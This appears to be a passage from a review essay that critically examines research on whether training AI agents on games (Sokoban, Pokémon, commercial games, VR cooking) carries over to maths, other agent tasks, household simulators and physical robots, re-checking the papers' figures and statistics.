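Game training did little to improve mathematics or coding performance in *LMGAME-BENCH*. After Sokoban training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 89.0% of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 89.5% before. Its success rate at writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. *Orak* reports a gain in mathematics for its 3B model but no transfer outside games for its 1B model.

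Sokoban training also helped the model with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which it rearranges three blocks into a target stack, but the gain depended on how the puzzle was presented. Success rose from 9.0% to 29.5% when a drawing made of text symbols showed the blocks, and from 17.9% to 32.7% when a list of numbers did. When ordinary sentences described the same puzzles, success barely changed, from 64.7% to 64.1%. Better planning should have helped with all three descriptions, so the model probably got better at reading compact layouts like the ones in Sokoban. When prompts asked for actions only, success on the sentence version rose from 34.0% to 44.9%, but this was still below the 64.7% the model achieved before training when it could think first.

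Lyu and colleagues claim more broadly that games teach informal skills that formal maths training leaves out. They trained models on maths problems, Matrix Games, tic-tac-toe, a social game called Who's the Spy, and combinations of these. They then averaged the models' scores on four general benchmarks, including the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

They combined the tasks in two ways. The ordinary way puts examples from every task into one batch and makes a single update to the model. Their own method, Coordinated Subtask Training, updates the model on one task at a time, in turn. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients for two tasks, which determine the direction of each update, and let *η* be the step size. After the first update, the second task's gradient is approximately

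*g*₂ − *η* *H*₂ *g*₁

where *H*₂ describes how *g*₂ changes as the model's parameters move. Averaged over different task orders, the additional term pushes the model towards parameters at which the tasks' gradients agree, so that an update for one task is less likely to undo another. Separate updates also keep rewards from very different games out of the same calculation.

| Training | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average |
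|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 53.4 |
| Maths only | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| Maths and three games, mixed | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| Maths and three games, in turn | 40.8 | 57.4 |

Lyu and colleagues report that adding games raised the 7B model's average from 42.00, with maths only, to 57.39. But the four scores behind the 42.00 actually average 52.5, so the gain is about 5 points instead of 15. (The table uses averages worked out from the individual scores. The printed average for the untrained 1.5B model, 27.10, doesn't match its scores either.)

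The smaller gain depends heavily on the training method. With ordinary mixing, adding three games improved either model's score by half a point or less compared with training on maths alone. The rest of the gain came from Coordinated Subtask Training, which might work just as well with three additional tasks that aren't games. Comparing training on maths only with training on tic-tac-toe only avoids this problem, but tic-tac-toe did better for the 7B model and maths did better for the 1.5B model. Tic-tac-toe training also lowered the 7B model's score on a separate maths test from 54.6 to 49.8.

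### Which training preserves other skills

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that agent training usually made a model worse at other tasks. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B in one environment at a time, either Sokoban, WebShop, ALFWorld or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and tested each trained model in the other environments. Scores fell in 16 of 18 cases, whereas Xi's group saw mostly gains.

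Differences in earlier training may explain part of the disagreement. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so the researchers gave the first version 20 steps of WebShop training, which raised its success rate to 34.4%. Sokoban training then cut this to 15.0%, perhaps because it overwrote a skill the model had just learned. The second version had also been trained on example runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, and its WebShop success rate fell much less, from 38.3% to 34.0%.

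Training on SciWorld or Sokoban harmed performance on other tasks the least. Liu and colleagues link this to the amount of information in each observation, measured by its length in characters, and to planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps an agent takes, with every failure counted as 50 steps. Sokoban scored high on both, with 3,114 characters and 44.0 steps. ALFWorld, which ranked last with the second version of the model, had 1,572 characters and 42.0 steps. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved laboratory skills better than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household.

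Four environments are too few to establish a rule with two properties, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. Sokoban's observations are long partly because the researchers listed the coordinates of the walls after the model failed to learn from a drawn grid. Another harness could describe the same puzzle in far less space.

They tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the training runs. With this text, 11 of 15 scores in other environments were higher than without it. After Sokoban training, for example, the success rate on WebShop tasks was 24.8% with the text and 15.0% without it. But only one of the 15 scores was higher than before training, so the text mostly limited the losses.

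Asking the model to reason step by step had a similar protective effect. Without reasoning, the second version gained more at Sokoban itself (60.7 points instead of 35.7) but did worse elsewhere, with a WebShop success rate of 25.8% instead of 34.0%. A model that acts without reasoning may learn shortcuts that work only in the training game. The version trained without reasoning was also tested without it, which could explain some of the difference.

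### Reusing methods from game harnesses

Methods can also carry over without changing a model's weights. A developer who finds a good way to keep a Pokémon agent working towards its goal can use the same method in a coding agent. The harness that Karten and colleagues built for Pokémon Emerald summarises long histories, keeps a high-level plan and uses a separate agent to check whether an objective is complete. All three would also be useful in a software project that takes days.

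The claim that such methods have carried over to coding agents is about engineering practice, so it needs different evidence from a claim about training. Similar features in two harnesses don't show that one team learned from the other. Game and coding agents both have limited context windows, so their developers may have found the same remedy independently. Even a documented case of borrowing wouldn't show that the method helped.

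Karten and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from coding to games, by connecting coding harnesses to Pokémon, and the agents lost track of the game. A controlled test of the claim would run the same model on the same long coding tasks with and without one component, such as the agent that checks objectives, and compare success. Both versions should have the same token budget, since a second agent uses computation that the first could have used for the task.

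## From games to household simulators and robots

A household simulator is a middle step between a video game and a robot. In ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated chores, the agent might have to find a mug in an unfamiliar room, wash it and put it away. The character in Pokémon Red, the agent in ALFRED and a robot arm are all embodied agents, but their situations differ a lot:

| | Pokémon Red | ALFRED | Robot arm |
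|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | From above, with the character always in view | Through the agent's own eyes | Cameras, whose view the arm can block |
| Actions | Eight buttons | Commands such as "move ahead" and "pick up" | Small continuous movements, many per second |
| Physics | The character moves a whole tile or stays put | A picked-up object simply attaches to the agent | Weight, friction and slipping |
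| Timing | Mostly waits for the player | Waits for each command | Objects keep moving |
| Reset | Load a saved game | Reload the room | Someone puts everything back |
| Cost of an error | Lost time | Lost time | Breakages, worn parts, possible injury |

Many game agents would be too slow to control a robot. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that plans 50 small movements of a simulated arm, carries out eight of them in 0.4 seconds, and then takes a new observation. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 26 seconds per tool call in its paused run of Portal, long enough for the arm's model to take about 65 observations.

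Some game skills could still be useful in a house. An agent looking for a mug has to search without repeating rooms, remember the way to the sink, and wash the mug before putting it away. In Pokémon Blue, finding the Card Key in Silph Co. also takes searching and route memory, and getting past the thirsty guard tests whether the agent can do things in the right order, because it has to get him a drink first.

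A button interface doesn't test grip, force or balance. When the Pokémon character faces an item and the player presses A, the item goes into the bag. A robot hand has to grasp a mug in the right place, hold it firmly without cracking it, and adjust if it slips. A walking robot also has to stay upright. The household benchmark ALFRED leaves out most of this too, so a good result is evidence that an agent can find things and plan chores, but little evidence that it can handle objects.

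Researchers try to train robots on game data because robot data takes a lot of labor to collect. *From Gameplay to Policy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people must constantly supervise the collection to handle resets, safety and demonstrations. For *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 14 people recorded 335 hours of computer use, mostly games, in a month. DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

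### PokeGym's household test

Zhang and colleagues present their ALFRED experiment as evidence of transfer from PokeGym to household tasks. They adapted GraphEvo, their method for improving an agent over repeated attempts, to ALFRED and ran it with the model Qwen3.6-35B. They don't describe giving the household agent any of the advice, image settings or action sequences that GraphEvo had developed in the Pokémon city.

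The test used 174 tasks in three groups. In state-changing tasks, the agent cleans, heats or cools an object before putting it somewhere. In inspection tasks, it examines an object under a lamp. In spatial tasks, it places two objects or uses a movable container. The score is the average percentage of a task's goal conditions that the agent meets, so partly completed tasks earn credit.

| Method | State-changing | Inspection | Spatial | All tasks |
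|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.22 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 8.05 |
| Reflexion (written lessons) | 12.22 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 7.18 |
| EvoTest (advice and actions) | 11.11 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
| Voyager (library of skills) | 11.11 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 10.92 |
| GraphEvo | 12.22 | 45.00 | 5.56 | 15.80 |

GraphEvo nearly doubled the model's score, but most of the gain came from inspection tasks, the smallest group. The averages imply that there were 30 of these, along with 90 state-changing tasks and 54 spatial ones, so the total gain is equivalent to completing 13.5 more tasks, 10.5 of them inspection tasks. On the state-changing tasks, which depend most on doing things in order, GraphEvo met no more goal conditions than the model alone, though it took shorter routes.

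The model alone also had no chance to practise, so Voyager is a fairer comparison. GraphEvo leads Voyager by 4.9 points, but the standard errors are 3.3 for GraphEvo and 2.4 for Voyager, so the lead could be due to chance.

Even a large, certain gain would show only that GraphEvo works in both PokeGym and ALFRED, since it could develop separate advice for each. To test whether what the agent learned in the game helps in a house, Zhang and colleagues would have to freeze the advice and action sequences from PokeGym and use them in ALFRED without further practice. They could then compare the result with the model alone and with advice that GraphEvo had developed somewhere other than a game. An escape sequence of two steps back and a right turn might well help in a cluttered kitchen, but directions to a Pokémon Center would not.

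### Training on many games

Three projects trained agents on a wide range of games and tested them on something new: SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), NitroGen (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) and D2E.

| Work | Training data | New test | Compared with | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA Team | Mostly human play in seven commercial games and three research environments | Two unseen games; generated worlds | The earlier SIMA 1 | No |
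| Magne and colleagues | 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games | A game left out of training | The same design trained only on that game | No |
| Choi and colleagues | 259 hours of recorded play, with or without 1,055 hours of YouTube video | Simulated arms and navigation; a real arm | The same model without game training | Yes, for one task |

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite that plays games from the screen image alone, using a keyboard and mouse. It was tested on two games it hadn't been trained on: the Viking survival game ASKA, and Minecraft, where it attempted 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, it had some success on 26 of the 50 kinds of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. The tasks weren't easy for people new to the games, who succeeded on about 32% of their first attempts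 at a subset of the tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft.

SIMA 1 didn't contain a Gemini model, so comparing it with SIMA 2 can't show how much of the improvement came from game training. SIMA 2 could also draw on what Gemini already knew about Minecraft. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, which is good evidence that the training taught SIMA 2 to operate those games. Running the same Gemini models, still without game training, in ASKA and Minecraft too would show how much of that ability carried over.

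The SIMA Team also put the agent into Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic worlds and responds to key presses. SIMA 2 could walk to places of interest there, but the team presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rates. In another experiment, the agent practised in generated city scenes, with Gemini models setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. Its scores then rose on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, where it hadn't practised. This is closer to transfer of a learned skill than GraphEvo's result in ALFRED, since the same trained agent moved from one setting to the other. But the tasks were mainly navigation and, like Pokémon, a photorealistic world with keyboard controls doesn't test whether an agent can grip objects.

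The training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original Gemini model's by 15.4% in maths, 19.5% in science and 8.4% in coding. The team calls this a minor regression, but that seems to understate a loss of nearly a fifth in science.

Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on videos that show the player's controller on screen, which let software detect the button presses. They left one game out of training, fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with a model of the same design trained only on that play. Earlier training on other games raised the completion rate by an average of 10% in a game seen from above at an angle and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain would raise a completion rate of 40% to 50%.

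The benefit was larger for skills that are more common across games. With 30 hours of play from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% on combat tasks, 25% on navigation and 5% on tasks peculiar to the game. The gains cannot come from route memory or long-term planning, because NitroGen chooses its next 16 actions from a single frame. The game also pauses while the model computes. Magne and colleagues adapted NitroGen's design from GR00T N1, a robot model.

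### From desktop games to a robot arm

Of the three groups, only Choi and colleagues tested their model on a physical robot. They trained InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model, to predict players' keyboard and mouse actions, then fine-tuned it for robot tasks. LIBERO tests a simulated arm on four sets of tasks, one of them with longer tasks. CANVAS tests navigation in simulated places, with some deliberately misleading instructions. The physical robot's task was to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. The table gives success rates in per cent.

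| Game training | LIBERO, all | LIBERO, long tasks | CANVAS | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 54.2 | 75.3 | 70 |
| Recorded play | 96.6 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 80 |
| Recorded play and YouTube | 92.2 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 80 |

The paper's results of 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS come from two different models, though its summary gives them as the results of one model trained on more than 1,300 hours of data. The model that scored 96.6% on LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark, was trained on the 259 hours of recorded play without the YouTube videos, and it was no better at navigation than the model without game training. Adding the videos raised the navigation score by eight points and lowered the LIBERO score by 4.4.

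The paper also says that skills from digital interactions "transfer effectively to real-world physical tasks". The evidence from a physical robot is 30 attempts per model at putting a cube in a box. The untrained model succeeded 21 times and each game-trained model 24 times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +32 percentage points, so game training may well have helped, but three more successes are too few to establish it.

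The simulated results are stronger. Zhou and colleagues followed them up using 223 hours of the same recordings and a different model, InternVLA-A1.5, which already had robot training. Its success rate rose from 85.9% to 90.6% across 2,000 attempts at LIBERO tasks.

The two studies found that games helped with different kinds of task. In Choi and colleagues' best LIBERO result, over four fifths of the gain came from the long tasks, which suggests that the model had learned from games to carry out steps in order. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the long tasks improved by only 2.4 points, while tasks about spatial arrangement improved by 9.2. Results on individual tasks varied even more. The arm put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but got two groceries into a basket in only 24, down from 42. Across all 40 tasks, 24 improved, ten got worse and six stayed the same.

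Neither study included a control given the same amount of training on non-game data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison.

In D2E, adding YouTube videos improved navigation scores but lowered robot-arm scores, which shows that specialised training data can raise one embodied benchmark and lower another. Choi and colleagues suggest that an arm needs precise examples, while navigation benefits from variety, even when software has guessed the players' actions. A developer who tested only navigation would have added the videos without noticing that they made arm control worse.

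Broader testing makes such trade-offs easier to spot. *Embodied Arena* (2025) covers 22 benchmarks and more than 30 models, both general and specialised for embodied tasks, and sorts the results into seven abilities, from recognising objects to planning tasks. Its benchmarks cover navigation, task planning and questions about scenes, so they would not detect a loss of skill in moving a robot arm.

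### Recording hands instead of buttons

A game can also record movements that are closer to a robot's. Li and colleagues built a virtual-reality cooking game in which players use their bare hands, and a headset tracks 26 joints in each hand. They used the recordings to train a small model to predict where to touch an object and where to move it next. They then trained this model together with a robot's control system, using a few demonstrations of the real task.

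With five demonstrations in simulation, three control systems succeeded in 64.8% of attempts on average. Adding the small model raised the average to 74.7% when the model had been trained on game data, but left it at 64.8% otherwise. Essentially all of the gain therefore came from the game data, although recordings of hands from outside a game might have worked just as well. With 50 demonstrations, the gain over the control systems alone fell from 10.0 points to 4.3. On real robots with few demonstrations, the gain was 18.3 points.

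This is better evidence than D2E's that something learned in a game can help a physical robot. However, the robot still has to learn how hard to squeeze from its own demonstrations, because the game supplies only places to touch and directions to move.

An even more direct approach is to train on a simulated copy of the real task. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a robot arm that moves a chess king between squares. The researchers fine-tuned the arm's model on 32 to 256 real demonstrations, with or without first training it on the same task in simulation. The simulated training helped in all five comparisons, especially when there were few real demonstrations.

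### One model, two abilities

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. The following month, Anthropic published *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a test of the same model on a four-legged robot. The test compared the model with two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts and had attempted the tasks in August 2025. One team had been allowed to use an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.1.

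Opus 4.7 worked without human help, apart from a researcher who plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved its commands. It took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had finished. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. Opus 4.1, working alone, had got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

The robot tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the camera and the laser sensor and writing software to detect a beach ball. So success at both Pokémon and these tasks doesn't show that skill at moving through a space carries over from games to robots. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement on the robot tasks to general scaling and say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. General capability could explain why a model does well at both.

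The tasks didn't test low-level control either. Opus 4.7 didn't have to work out how to move the robot's motors, for example.

It also failed to fetch the ball, the task that gave the project its name. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control where it went. Human volunteers managed this with a handheld controller, by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push, but their attempts to program the robot to do it also failed. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.
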